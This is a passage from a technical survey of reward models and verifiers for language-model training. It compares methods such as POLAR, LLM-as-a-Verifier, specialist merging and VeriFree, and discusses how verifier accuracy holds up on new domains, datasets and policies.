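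The verifier's binary score is a single token, 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. For the soft score, the developer reads the probability p that the verifier gave to the token it chose:

reward = p(1) if the verdict is 1, and 1 − p(0) if the verdict is 0.

A verdict of 1 with 80% confidence gives a reward of 0.8, and a verdict of 0 with 70% confidence gives a reward of 0.3, so doubtful matches receive partial credit.

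Soft scores helped in some settings. On college-level questions from dozens of subjects, an untrained policy answered 15.0% correctly. Training with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, raised this to 24.2% using a rule, 27.3% using the verifier's binary scores and 31.2% using its soft scores. With a variant called REINFORCE++, soft and binary scores led to almost the same accuracy, 29.0% and 29.1%. In mathematics, soft scores did not help under any of three algorithms, probably because the verifier nearly always judged with high confidence whether two answers matched.

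The verifier's advantage over the rule grew with the number of training questions. As that number rose from 20,000 to 100,000, accuracy on the college-level questions fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule and rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the verifier. The frozen verifier also worked on two collections of questions it had not been trained on. Policies trained on these collections scored 39.8% and 44.0% with the verifier, compared with 29.4% and 33.9% with the rule.

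Two features of the set-up favour the verifier. First, the rule gave credit only if the answer contained the reference text, and the mathematics references averaged between 34 and 54 words, so a correct answer in other words had little chance of getting credit. Second, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct graded the final tests, and the policies had been trained with a verifier that imitates it. Its grades agreed closely with GPT-4o's, so they were probably fair, but an independent grader would have made the comparison stronger.

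Both verifiers need a reference answer for every prompt, which developers may have during training but usually lack afterwards. If a user asks a new question and the system generates 16 candidate answers, neither verifier can choose among them because there is no reference answer.

### Closeness to a target policy

When no single answer is correct, a reference can still be an example of good behaviour. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea with POLAR, a reward model that scores a response by estimating how likely it is to have come from the same policy as a reference response.

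The idea comes from a known result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Let π₀ be the starting policy, β the strength of the penalty and r the reward. The best policy under that objective is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln[π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β ln Z(x).

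A response deserves a high reward if the target policy produces it much more often than the starting policy does. With β = 1, a response that the target produces four times as often gets a reward of ln 4, or about 1.39, plus a constant that is the same for every response to that prompt. Choosing a reward therefore amounts to choosing a target policy. Dou and colleagues conclude that a reward model can first learn to tell policies apart, without human labels, and then learn which differences people care about.

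In pretraining, two language models continue the same text. Model A writes two continuations, A₁ and A₂, and model B writes one, B₁. The reward model sees A₁ as the reference and must score A₂ above B₁. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with a reference added:

loss = −ln σ(r(x, A₁, A₂) − r(x, A₁, B₁)).

The researchers generated 3.6 trillion tokens using models drawn from a pool of 184 models and intermediate versions of models. Pretraining the 7-billion-parameter reward model took 175 hours on 912 high-end graphics processors. A short second stage adds human preferences, using 150,000 prompts for which people had ranked three responses. The best response serves as the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst. This stage took about half an hour on 16 processors.

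POLAR uses few human rankings, but they are essential. On a preference test with 12 kinds of task, the 1.8-billion-parameter version averaged 66.3% after pretraining alone and 74.0% after training on the rankings as well. The best conventional reward model in that comparison, Skywork-Reward-27B, averaged 72.4%. POLAR was 25 points ahead of Skywork on science and mathematics questions but slightly behind it on harmlessness.

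POLAR's results are more impressive when it is used to train policies. The researchers trained four policies with each reward model and averaged their scores on 20 benchmarks. The strongest competing reward model was WorldPM-72B, a conventional model about ten times POLAR's size.

| Policy | Before training | WorldPM-72B | POLAR-1.8B | POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.49 | 60.49 | 62.60 | 63.18 |
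| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.36 | 49.64 | 52.71 | 56.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.95 | 58.83 | 60.35 | 60.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.49 | 67.15 | 68.55 | 70.47 |

Fine-tuning the InternLM policy directly on the reference responses, which came from strong models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, left its average unchanged at 56.44, so the references alone don't explain the gain. A conventional reward model trained on the same human rankings as POLAR-7B raised the average to 59.73. Adding references raised it to 60.76, and adding the pretraining, which teaches the model to distinguish policies, raised it to 63.18. Of the total gain of 6.7 points, about half came from ordinary preference training, 1.0 from the references and 2.4 from the pretraining.

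The table covers policies from three families trained with the same reward model, POLAR, but all three families also contributed to POLAR's pretraining data. The pool of models that generated the data included the Llama policy, both Qwen policies, and 78 intermediate versions of the base model behind the InternLM policy. POLAR could perform worse on a policy from outside the pool, but the experiment doesn't include one.

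Scoring responses by their closeness to a reference can heavily penalize correct answers for differences in style, as in an example about the number of r's in "strawberry". The reference gives the correct answer, three. A candidate with the same wording scored 0.69, and a slightly reworded one scored −1.34. Another correct candidate, which spelled out the word and counted the r's, scored −6.48, closer to a plainly wrong answer at −9.52 than to the reworded one. POLAR still ranked the right answers above the wrong ones. By the same logic, a response that improves on its reference may lose reward for departing from it.

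A new application therefore needs a good reference response for every training prompt. A stronger model can write these cheaply if one exists, but a laboratory training the strongest model available would have to pay experts or do without. Dou and colleagues report early signs that a reference written for a different but similar prompt can also work, which would lower the cost. On the other hand, developers can change the standard by changing the references, without retraining the reward model as they would have to with a conventional scalar one.

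### Graded probabilities from a prompted model

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) prompts a capable language model instead of training a reward model. The prompt contains a task, criteria for the domain and two trajectories, which are complete records of what an agent did. The model analyses both trajectories and scores each on a 20-step scale, using letters for the steps so that every score is a single token.

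An ordinary judge reports only the most probable score, and fine differences disappear. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line, 27% of such comparisons ended in a tie. LLM-as-a-Verifier reads the probability of every score and takes the average. For a trajectory τ it computes

R(x, τ) = (1 / CK) × Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | x, c, τ) × φ(v_g),

where v_g is a score token, φ(v_g) its numerical value, C the number of criteria and K the number of repeated evaluations. Suppose the model gives one trajectory a 60% chance of 15 and a 40% chance of 16, and gives the other a 90% chance of 15 and a 10% chance of 14. An ordinary judge would report 15 for both. The averages are 15.4 and 14.9.

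Kwok and colleagues give an example in which two agents had to speed up a slow database query without changing its result. Both new queries were faster. One agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the outputs, while the other tested its query only on a new database it had made. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified this difference but described it mildly. Rounding scores to whole numbers can erase such a mild preference.

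With the same judge, increasing the number of score tokens from 1 to 20 raised accuracy on pairs of successful and failed Terminal-Bench attempts from 73.1% to 77.5%. Repeating the evaluation 16 times raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.4%. Combining three criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any one of them. These gains are useful, but the judge still got more than a fifth of the pairs wrong. Like DeepSeek-GRM's voting, the method makes better use of the model's existing knowledge but doesn't add to it.

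A developer choosing among 20 attempts could compare every pair, which takes 190 comparisons. The researchers use a shorter tournament instead. They arrange the attempts in a random ring and compare neighbours, so that each attempt appears once in first position and once in second. They then compare each of the top k attempts with every other attempt. For N attempts, this takes N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2 comparisons in total, or 74 when N is 20 and k is 3.

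The tournament rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, then uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn each pair of scores into a win probability. Because two scores can differ by at most 1, the win probability can't exceed 73%. It is therefore useful for ranking attempts but isn't a calibrated probability.

The framework reached 86.5% on Terminal-Bench, 78.2% on SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software) and 73.3% on MedAgentBench (medical tasks for agents). On RoboRewardBench, it picked the better of two robot trajectories 87.4% of the time. All four results were the best reported at the time. The first three are success rates for a whole system, so they depend on the quality of the attempts as well as on the verifier. On Terminal-Bench, a perfect selector with access to every system on the public leaderboard would have reached 98.9%, which leaves considerable room for better verification.

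Kwok and colleagues also used their scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. A robot policy rewarded only for success needed about 1.8 times as much experience as one trained with the scores, and it ended with a lower success rate. For a language model learning mathematics, the ratio was only about 1.1.

This design needs no training data, so it is the quickest to apply to a new domain. It does need a model that can identify what matters in the domain, and a person who can write down the criteria. It also uses the model's probabilities, which some companies don't reveal for their models. The paper proposes a two-stage workaround for those models.

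### Specialists merged into one model

Developers can also train one generative reward model on preference pairs from many domains and hope that it learns to judge them all. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *RM-OPD* that the domains can interfere with each other. They started from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and added one domain at a time to its reinforcement learning data. The table gives the model's accuracy on three parts of RewardBench.

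| Training data | Safety (%) | Mathematics (%) | Code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.89 | 86.58 | 86.79 |
| Mathematics | 68.92 | 96.42 | 91.57 |
| Mathematics and code | 67.97 | 93.96 | 93.39 |
| Mathematics, code and safety | 82.16 | 92.62 | 93.80 |

Training on mathematics made the model worse at judging safety, and each later addition took something from mathematics. A line of algebra shows how this can happen. Let L_e be the loss on domain e, g_e its gradient, λ_e the domain's weight in the mixture and η the size of a training step. One step on the mixture changes the loss on domain e by approximately

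ΔL_e ≈ −η × [λ_e |g_e|² + Σ_{d≠e} λ_d (g_e · g_d)].

The first term is the domain's progress from its own examples. The products g_e · g_d are negative when another domain pulls the weights in an opposing direction. Suppose three domains have equal weight, and for one of them its own term is 1 and the two products are −0.2 and −0.9. The sum is then negative, so that domain's loss goes up. The accuracies are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it.

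Despite the interference, the final model was better than the untrained one in all three domains, though it fell short of what a specialist could achieve. Some domains also helped each other. Adding code to the training mixture raised accuracy in judging mathematics, averaged over four benchmarks, from 83.9% to 84.7%, but then adding safety lowered it to 81.8%.

Su and colleagues propose to train the specialists separately and merge them afterwards, much as DeepSeek and NVIDIA merged specialist policies. One reward model learns mathematics, one code and one safety. A student model with the same starting weights then writes its own judgements on prompts from all three domains. The system routes each judgement to the matching specialist, which compares its own probability for every token with the student's. The learning signal is

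ln q(token) − ln p(token),

where q is the specialist's probability and p the student's. If the specialist gives a token 60% and the student gives it 30%, the signal is +0.69 and the student learns to use that token more. In ordinary reinforcement learning the student would hear only whether its final verdict was right, and that single fact would have to serve for a critique thousands of tokens long.

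Two additions improve the merger. The first is to weight the domains equally. Judgements about mathematics are long and made up 63% of all tokens, so they would otherwise have dominated training. Without equal weighting, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 points on safety. The second is to show the specialists written criteria that the student never sees, so that the student learns the criteria and needs no special prompt later.

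Across 16 benchmark subsets, the merged model averaged 76.1%, compared with 72.7% for plain mixed training and 75.1% for choosing the right specialist for each subset. When the researchers started from an ordinary chat model instead, the merged model averaged 75.4%, ahead of mixed training at 71.5% but behind the specialists at 77.4%. Merging therefore preserved most or all of the specialists' performance, so a developer could replace three models with one.

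A harder test of generality is a domain that none of the specialists had been trained on. On chat comparisons from RM-Bench, the starting model scored 59.43%. Plain mixed training on three other domains lowered this to 58.14%, while the merged model reached 60.98%. Both changes are small, and 61% is a weak result on a test where guessing yields 50%. Results on creative writing were inconsistent. The merged model beat mixed training by 5.3 points at finding the best of several pieces, but lost to it, 64.96% to 67.72%, at comparing pieces in pairs.

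In DeepSeek-GRM's training mixture, by contrast, mathematics data helped with chat. Removing it lowered accuracy on difficult chat comparisons from 78.3% to 70.4%. The mixture also included chat preferences and a large amount of general instruction data, neither of which was in the mathematics, code and safety data used in *RM-OPD*. A reward model can probably gain from specialist data if broad data preserves its other skills, but nobody has tested this directly by comparing the two methods side by side.

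Once trained, the merged model needs only a prompt and two responses. Extending it to a new domain requires labelled preference pairs, a new specialist and another round of merging, which produces a different reward model. The specialists must also share the student's token vocabulary and expose their token probabilities, which excludes most commercial models as teachers. If a specialist assigns high probability to a wrong judgment, the student learns that error.

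### Training without a verifier

For some tasks a developer may not need a verifier of any kind. VeriFree, a method from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, trains a policy on questions with reference answers and uses the policy's own probabilities as the reward. The policy writes its reasoning z for a question x. The training program then attaches the reference answer a and reads off how probable the policy finds it at that point. Training maximises

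J = E[π(a | x, z)],

where the average runs over questions and over the reasoning that the policy produces. If some reasoning leads the policy to give the reference answer with 80% probability, that reasoning earns 0.8.

When only one wording counts as correct, J is exactly the policy's chance of answering correctly. A verifier that awards 1 or 0 to sampled answers estimates the same quantity with more noise, since a line of reasoning that deserves 0.8 sometimes earns nothing. The gradient of J is

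E[π(a | x, z) × (∇ ln π(z | x) + ∇ ln π(a | x, z))],

so each update makes successful reasoning more likely and also strengthens the step from that reasoning to the answer. Zhou and colleagues found that VeriFree matched or exceeded training with a learned verifier on MMLU-Pro, on two sets of graduate-level questions and in mathematics, and that it used less computing power.

This is a good argument against building a verifier for short exam answers, but it applies to little else. VeriFree still needs the reference answer, and it is stricter about wording than General-Verifier. A policy that usually writes 4.9 N·m gets little credit when the reference is 4.9 J. The method fails for essays because even an excellent writer has almost no chance of reproducing a particular 500-word text. It also cannot choose among answers to a new question, which has no reference answer.

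VeriFree also produces no judge that another policy could reuse. The reward comes from the policy being trained, and a second policy would assign a different probability to the same answer after the same reasoning. A developer who moves to a new policy can keep the questions and reference answers, but the scores then come from the new policy.

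## Accuracy on new tasks and domains

Benchmarks usually report one average accuracy, but a developer who reuses a reward model needs its accuracy on one application. The average is a weighted sum:

average accuracy = Σₖ (share of prompts of kind k) × (accuracy on kind k).

Suppose a reward model judges 90% of pairs correctly when the prompts are easy and 60% when they are hard. On a benchmark where 80% of the prompts are easy, it scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84%. In an application where 80% are hard, it scores 66%, although its accuracy on each kind of prompt has not changed.

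A reward model's average accuracy can hide large differences across difficulty levels and domains. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on about 6,800 preference pairs and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark whose hard pairs require the model to notice subtle differences in content and ignore style. Its average accuracy was 68.0%, but it scored 87.2% on easy pairs and 44.9% on hard ones, which is worse than guessing. It scored 91.2% on safety and 54.2% on programming, so a team building a coding assistant would learn little from the average.

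A breakdown of accuracy by subject helps only if the subject means the same thing in the test and the application. In *RMGAP*, a leading scalar reward model scored 67.7% on writing and a generative verifier scored 62.4%. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which removes objective signs of quality from its writing samples, scalar reward models scored 52.7% and generative ones that reason explicitly scored 81.8%. So which type of reward model is better at writing depends on the test. Accuracy in the second benchmark also varied by genre, with individual models scoring from 18.2% to 92%.

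### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses

In an early experiment, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) separated the two forms of distribution shift. For *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, they took a reward model that scored English summaries and translated the source texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. Translation should rarely change which summary is better, so apart from errors introduced by the translation software, most of the lost accuracy should reflect mistakes by the reward model.

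| Source text | Summaries | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3 | 14.5 |
| Translated | English | 70.3 | 10.8 |
| English | Translated | 65.7 | 20.0 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4 | 19.8 |

Accuracy fell by 6.6 points on unfamiliar responses and by 2.0 points on unfamiliar prompts. One likely reason for the difference is that both responses in a pair share the prompt, so an error that the prompt causes can cancel out when the model compares them. Another likely reason is that the model largely ignored the source text when judging summaries. When LeVine and colleagues replaced that text with random words, accuracy fell less than they expected. A reward model like that would lose little accuracy on new prompts but would still be a poor judge of whether a summary is faithful.

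They also randomly inserted, deleted and replaced words to control the size of the shift. When responses were slightly damaged, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident. When they were badly damaged, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on normal text. Mildly unfamiliar responses may therefore be more dangerous than very unfamiliar ones, although the preference labels become doubtful once the text is mostly nonsense. The experiment covers one early reward model and one task, so its exact figures are weak evidence about current models.

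Reward models that perform equally well on familiar data can differ on unfamiliar data. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary scalar reward models with the implicit ones from direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a policy directly on preference pairs, and the change in the policy's log-probability for a response can then be used to score that response. The ordinary model won 52% of the comparisons on data like the training set. On other datasets it won more than 90%, by an average of 3 accuracy points and at most 7.

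How much accuracy a reward model loses on a new task depends on what it has to detect. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) describes a reward model that scores a robot's progress from camera images. Rewording the instructions lowered its pairwise accuracy by 0.002. When the researchers trained it on opening a drawer and tested it on closing one, accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.51. Most of that drop came from random movements, for which the true reward is almost always zero. On expert demonstrations, the rank correlation with the true reward fell only from 0.94 to 0.72. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites a similar pattern in text, where a process reward model trained on mathematics worked in physics and chemistry but performed much worse in psychology and history.

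### Moving between preference datasets

Even applications that share a broad goal, such as helpfulness, can differ enough to affect a reward model's accuracy. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* uses three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets. The researchers trained a reward model on one dataset and tested it, without further training, on the others in the same group. The table gives accuracies for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on each helpfulness dataset's original labels.

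| Trained on | HelpSteer3 (%) | Anthropic Helpful (%) | UltraFeedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

Each column shows the loss from importing a reward model instead of training one on local data. The loss ranges from 3.8 to 11.7 points, and it averages 5.2 points across all six datasets and both model families.

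The experiments were designed mainly to test weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. This setup stands in for a future in which people must supervise systems more capable than themselves. A small teacher learned from half the training data and labelled the other half for a larger student. With the simplest method, the student beat its teacher on the unseen dataset in 22 of 24 combinations.

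There were exceptions, and results on the original dataset did not predict them. One Qwen student scored 0.3 points higher than its teacher on HelpSteer3, the dataset it was trained on, but 2.6 points lower on Anthropic Helpful. This happened even with the researchers' own method, which keeps the student's internal representations close to those of the pretrained model. A large Qwen model trained on the original labels also beat the small teacher on HelpSteer3, by 3.5 points, but scored about a point lower on Anthropic Helpful.

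One method cut the average shortfall on unseen datasets from 6.4 to 5.5 points, relative to a strong model trained on the target dataset's own labels. Only 0.2 of the remaining 5.5 points came from the weak labels. The rest came from the difference between datasets, so better labels for the old dataset won't remove it.

Differing standards may explain part of that gap. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens and its preferred responses 389, compared with 162 and 56 for Anthropic Helpful. People labelled both datasets, while UltraFeedback takes its preferences from GPT-4's ratings.

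### Choosing a judge for specialised work

A reward model's rank on a general benchmark, which developers often use to choose a model, is a rough guide to how well it judges legal answers. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 pairs of answers to legal questions in Chinese. Legal annotators wrote a rubric for each question, rules or a language model scored the answers, and people checked the resulting preferences. Strong general language models did best, led by Claude Opus 4.7 with 86.9%, while the best scalar reward model scored 78.1%.

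Preference training on general data improved accuracy only a little. Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.4% when prompted to judge, and a Skywork reward model built on it scored 70.9%. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 75.7% and 78.1%. In this rough comparison, preference training added about 3 points, while using Qwen instead of Llama added 7 or 8. Training in law did not ensure accuracy across legal tasks. LegalOne-8B, a language model specialised in law, scored 83.5% on legal knowledge but 54.8% on legal writing, where Qwen3-8B scored 70.6%.

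Rankings also changed between tasks within law. GPT-5.5 beat the older GPT-4.1 overall, 83.7% to 79.0%, but GPT-4.1 led 83.1% to 73.0% on decisions, such as predicting a criminal sentence or the outcome of a case. A reference answer raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on decisions from 78.9% to 93.9%, so giving a judge better information can help more than switching to a better one. Small gaps among the leading models mean little, because the people who rechecked a sample of pairs for Huang and colleagues agreed only about 80% of the time.

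For research reports, general benchmarks predict the ranking of models better. Liu and colleagues found a strong correlation between models' results on DeepResearch RewardBench and their results on RewardBench and RewardBench 2. They conclude that a general score can stand in for a test on research reports. However, a general score predicts only a model's rank, not its accuracy on reports. Scalar reward models that do well on general benchmarks mostly scored between 59% and 68% on pairs of reports. Because the benchmark has only 160 pairs, each score also has a margin of error of 6 or 7 points, which is too wide to separate the best few models.

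A judge's accuracy can depend as much on how a developer uses it as on the subject. GPT-4.1 was the most accurate judge of pairs of reports, at 91.9%, but it picked the best of three reports only 60.1% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 81.9% on pairs and 91.3% on sets of three. When Liu and colleagues asked language models to score each report separately instead of comparing them, accuracy on pairs fell by an average of 24.8 points. The models gave most reports 80 or 85, which produced many ties. This is a serious weakness for reinforcement learning, where many algorithms need a separate score for each response.

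Weng and Huang (2026), in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, measured the loss from choosing a verifier by how well it detects the wrong kind of error. For each of 400 videos, they paired one true statement with two false ones. In one video, a phone appears while some jars are partly hidden. The first false statement was that the phone never appears, and the second was that the jars are fully visible when it does. A verifier can reject the first by spotting the phone, but it must also check the jars to reject the second.

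The candidates were four open models, each tested both answering directly and writing out its reasoning first. Choosing the best performer on denials always led to InternVL answering directly, which scored 54.1% on false details in videos held back from the selection, barely above chance. Choosing on false details led to Qwen and a score of 63.0%, which was 8.9 points higher (95% interval 2.5 to 15.3). InternVL had done well on denials partly because it could often reject them without seeing the video. When Weng and Huang removed the video, its accuracy on denials fell only from 86.5% to 74.6%.

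Wrong details were also the most common error in practice. Weng and Huang labelled 100 wrong answers from another model and found that 73 contained a wrong detail and only 3 denied the event. That model's first answers were right 44.0% of the time. Accuracy rose to about 53% when Qwen chose among five answers, but only to about 48% when InternVL chose, so relying on the wrong test lost roughly half of the improvement. The size of the loss is uncertain. On a single split of 200 videos for selection and 200 for testing, it was 4.8 points, and the interval, about 13 points wide, included zero.

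These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues. A general benchmark can separate weak judges from strong ones, but the choice among strong judges may depend on errors that are rare in the benchmark.

### A verifier that helped on one task and hurt on another

A verifier's accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't show what happens when a policy learns from its verdicts. In *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, Lin (2026) used the same training recipe on two sets of questions about images: MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning, and MMMU, which covers 30 subjects. The policy wrote four answers to each question, and a frozen verifier, either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored them without seeing the correct answer. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair, and the policy learned from these pairs through DPO.

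On MathVista, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy trained with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier improved from 65.4% to 75.0% on the training questions. The improvement carried over to 300 held-out questions, where accuracy rose from 65.0% to 73.0%.

Lin tested three policies on MMMU with each of the two verifiers. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in points, across the six combinations.

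| Source of the preferences | Training questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | +3.52 | −1.42 |
| Verifier, confident choices only | +5.87 | +0.98 |
| Correct answers | +6.67 | +0.80 |

A developer who looked only at results on the training questions would have concluded that the verifier worked. Lin calls this silent negative transfer. The contrast with MathVista is smaller when the policy and verifier are the same. That combination gained 3.8 points on the MMMU training questions and lost 0.8 on the held-out ones.

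Lin explains the difference with three directions in which training could move the policy's weights. Let g_V be the direction that the verifier's preferences produce, g_P the direction that correct preferences would produce on the training questions, and g_Q the direction that correct preferences would produce on the held-out questions. Two cosines measure how well they agree:

F = cos(g_V, g_P) and T = cos(g_P, g_Q).

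Lin calls F fidelity and T transferability. A cosine of 1 means that two directions are the same, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they are opposite. If F is low, the model learns the wrong thing from the verifier. If T is low, even learning the right thing on the training questions does little for the held-out ones.

A small step along g_V helps on the held-out questions if cos(g_V, g_Q) is positive. To bound that cosine, scale the three directions to length 1 and call them v, p and q. Split v and q into a part along p and a part at right angles to it:

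v = F p + √(1 − F²) a,

q = T p + √(1 − T²) b,

where a and b have length 1 and are at right angles to p. Multiplying the two gives

cos(g_V, g_Q) = F T + √(1 − F²) √(1 − T²) (a · b).

The product a · b can't be lower than −1, so

cos(g_V, g_Q) ≥ F T − √(1 − F²) √(1 − T²).

The right-hand side is the cosine of the sum of two angles, arccos F and arccos T. It is positive when

arccos F + arccos T < 90°.

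This is the safe-transfer condition. If both cosines are positive, it is the same as F² + T² > 1. The verifier turns the update away from the correct direction by one angle, and the change of questions turns the correct direction by another. If the two angles add up to less than 90°, the update must still point at least partly in the correct direction.

In the MathVista run, F was 0.76 and T was 0.78. The corresponding angles are 40.5° and 38.7°, so their sum is below the 90° limit by a margin of 10.7°. For the 8-billion-parameter policy with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MMMU, F was 0.38 and T was 0.31, so the angles add up to about 140° and the condition fails. The measured cosine between the verifier's direction and the held-out direction was −0.13, and this combination lost 4.9 points. With T at 0.31, F would have had to be above 0.95 to guarantee a helpful step.

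Failing the condition doesn't prove that training will do harm, because the bound assumes that the two errors point in opposite directions. For example, Lin's filter, which keeps a pair only if the verifier scores the chosen answer at least 0.9, raised F to 0.66 for the same policy and verifier. The condition still failed, by 30.6°, but the held-out cosine rose to +0.22.

The filter removes reversals, pairs in which the verifier prefers a wrong answer to a right one. At the start of DPO, a reversed pair pushes the weights in exactly the opposite direction from the correct pair. If all correctly ordered pairs gave the same update and a share ρ of them were reversed at random, the average update would be (1 − 2ρ) times the correct one. For the smallest policy with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the filter cut reversals from 12.0% to 4.6%. By contrast, in Lin's test, keeping the pairs with the largest gap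 between the two scores lowered the share of chosen answers that were correct from 52% to 47%. Keeping the same number of pairs by the chosen answer's own score raised that share to 87%.

The evidence has several weaknesses. The held-out MMMU test has 200 questions, so a change of 1.42 points is about three questions. All six combinations used the same questions, so averaging the results doesn't remove the effect of chance in which questions were included. One combination accounts for more than half of the total loss, and two of the six improved. Lin saw the same pattern on a third dataset, ScienceQA, with a gain of 5.1 points on training questions and a loss of 1.2 on 300 held-out ones, but that loss is also only about four questions.

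Training on correct preferences added only 0.80 points on held-out MMMU questions, so the training recipe and the questions account for most of the failure to improve. The verifier accounts for the difference between +0.80 and −1.42, about 2.2 points. Checking the safe-transfer condition also requires correct answers for both sets of questions, and a developer who has those could measure held-out accuracy directly. The condition is useful for diagnosis, because a low F means the developer needs a better verifier or stricter filtering, while a low T means they need different training questions.

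### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A developer without correct answers might hope that the reward model will at least flag the inputs it doesn't understand. LeVine and colleagues tried a measure called the energy score, which combines the scores of the two responses:

E = −ln(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Low scores for both responses give a high energy, which the method treats as a sign of unfamiliar input. Given one normal and one unfamiliar example, the energy score identified the unfamiliar one 73% of the time when the responses were translated and 63% of the time when only the prompt was translated, compared with 50% for guessing. The measure is also flawed in principle, because adding 5 to both scores changes the energy without changing the model's preference.

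Xu and colleagues avoid this problem with a reward model that reads both responses together and predicts the preference directly. It divides its raw prediction by an uncertainty term,

u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ),

where φ is a list of features of the pair, λ sets the strength of the adjustment, and Σ is small in directions that the training data cover well and large elsewhere. A pair unlike the training data therefore gets a large u and a less confident prediction. When u exceeds a threshold, the system sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a slower and more accurate judge.

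On RM-Bench, using the reward model's uncertainty estimate to choose 27% of pairs to send to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy from 68.0% to 76.6%, compared with 73.5% when the same number were chosen at random. Sending 44% raised it to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% at random and 88.1% when DeepSeek-R1 judged every pair. The uncertainty estimate is useful, but it misses many errors. With 44% of all pairs sent, 34.7% of the hard pairs were still judged incorrectly, compared with 21.1% when DeepSeek-R1 judged all of them. At least 13.6% of the hard pairs were therefore misjudged by the reward model and never sent to DeepSeek-R1.

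Other methods estimate uncertainty from disagreement between scores or from how unusual a response is. One approach trains several scoring layers, called an ensemble, on the same base model and uses the spread of their scores. *RewardUQ* treats a prediction as confident if the score ranges for the two responses don't overlap, so a developer can count the predictions that are confident but wrong. The researchers found that the model's size and starting weights mattered more than the method of estimating uncertainty, and they recommend starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a second network to predict the frozen reward model's internal state on typical responses. A large prediction error marks a response as unusual, so the method treats its reward with caution.

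None of these methods can detect that a new client judges answers by a different standard. A one-line answer about a drug dose and a page of qualifications may both closely resemble the reward model's training data, and the model can prefer one with high confidence when the client would prefer the other.

### Relabelling a local sample

A small set of local labels catches both kinds of failure. The developer draws prompts from the new application, collects pairs of responses from the policy that will run there, and has people who know the application's standard choose the better one. The reward model's accuracy on those pairs is an estimate of its accuracy in use. If p is the measured accuracy and n the number of pairs, the 95% margin is approximately

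±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

If a reward model is 80% accurate on 400 test pairs, the 95% margin of error is ±3.9 points, so its true accuracy is probably between 76% and 84%. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs. Chen and colleagues paid roughly $3.50 per document for expert annotation of long research documents. Even at that price, 400 pairs, or 800 documents, would cost about $2,800.

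Because the prompts come from the application, easy and hard ones appear in the same proportions as in real use, so the average accuracy is the figure the developer needs. Estimates for smaller groups are less certain. If 100 of the 400 pairs have hard prompts and the reward model gets 60 of them right, the margin of error for that group is nearly 10 percentage points. A developer who cares most about hard prompts should label more of them, then weight each group by its share of real prompts when computing the overall average.

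The same sample can be used to choose between two reward models. The comparison is more precise than their separate margins of error suggest, because only the pairs on which the models disagree affect it. Suppose they disagree on 80 of the 400 pairs, and the first is right on 52 of those and the second on 28. The first leads by 24 pairs, or 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.3 points. With two separate samples of 400, the margin would be about 5.5 points, barely small enough to distinguish a 6-point lead from chance.

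The wrong answers in the sample should be ones that the policy produced. Invented errors are easier to collect, but Weng and Huang's results show how they can favour the wrong verifier. Having a second person label about 100 of the pairs would also be useful. If two experts agree on only 80% of them, a reward model that matches the labels 78% of the time already agrees with them almost as often as the experts agree with each other, and a much higher score may only mean that it has learned one annotator's habits.

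## Judging the outputs of a different model

A local sample measures a verifier's accuracy on one policy's answers, but developers often replace policies. Suppose a new policy generates answers for the same task, and the developer uses the verifier only to evaluate or select them, not for training. The correct verdict on any given answer stays the same, but the verifier's accuracy may change because it now judges different answers.

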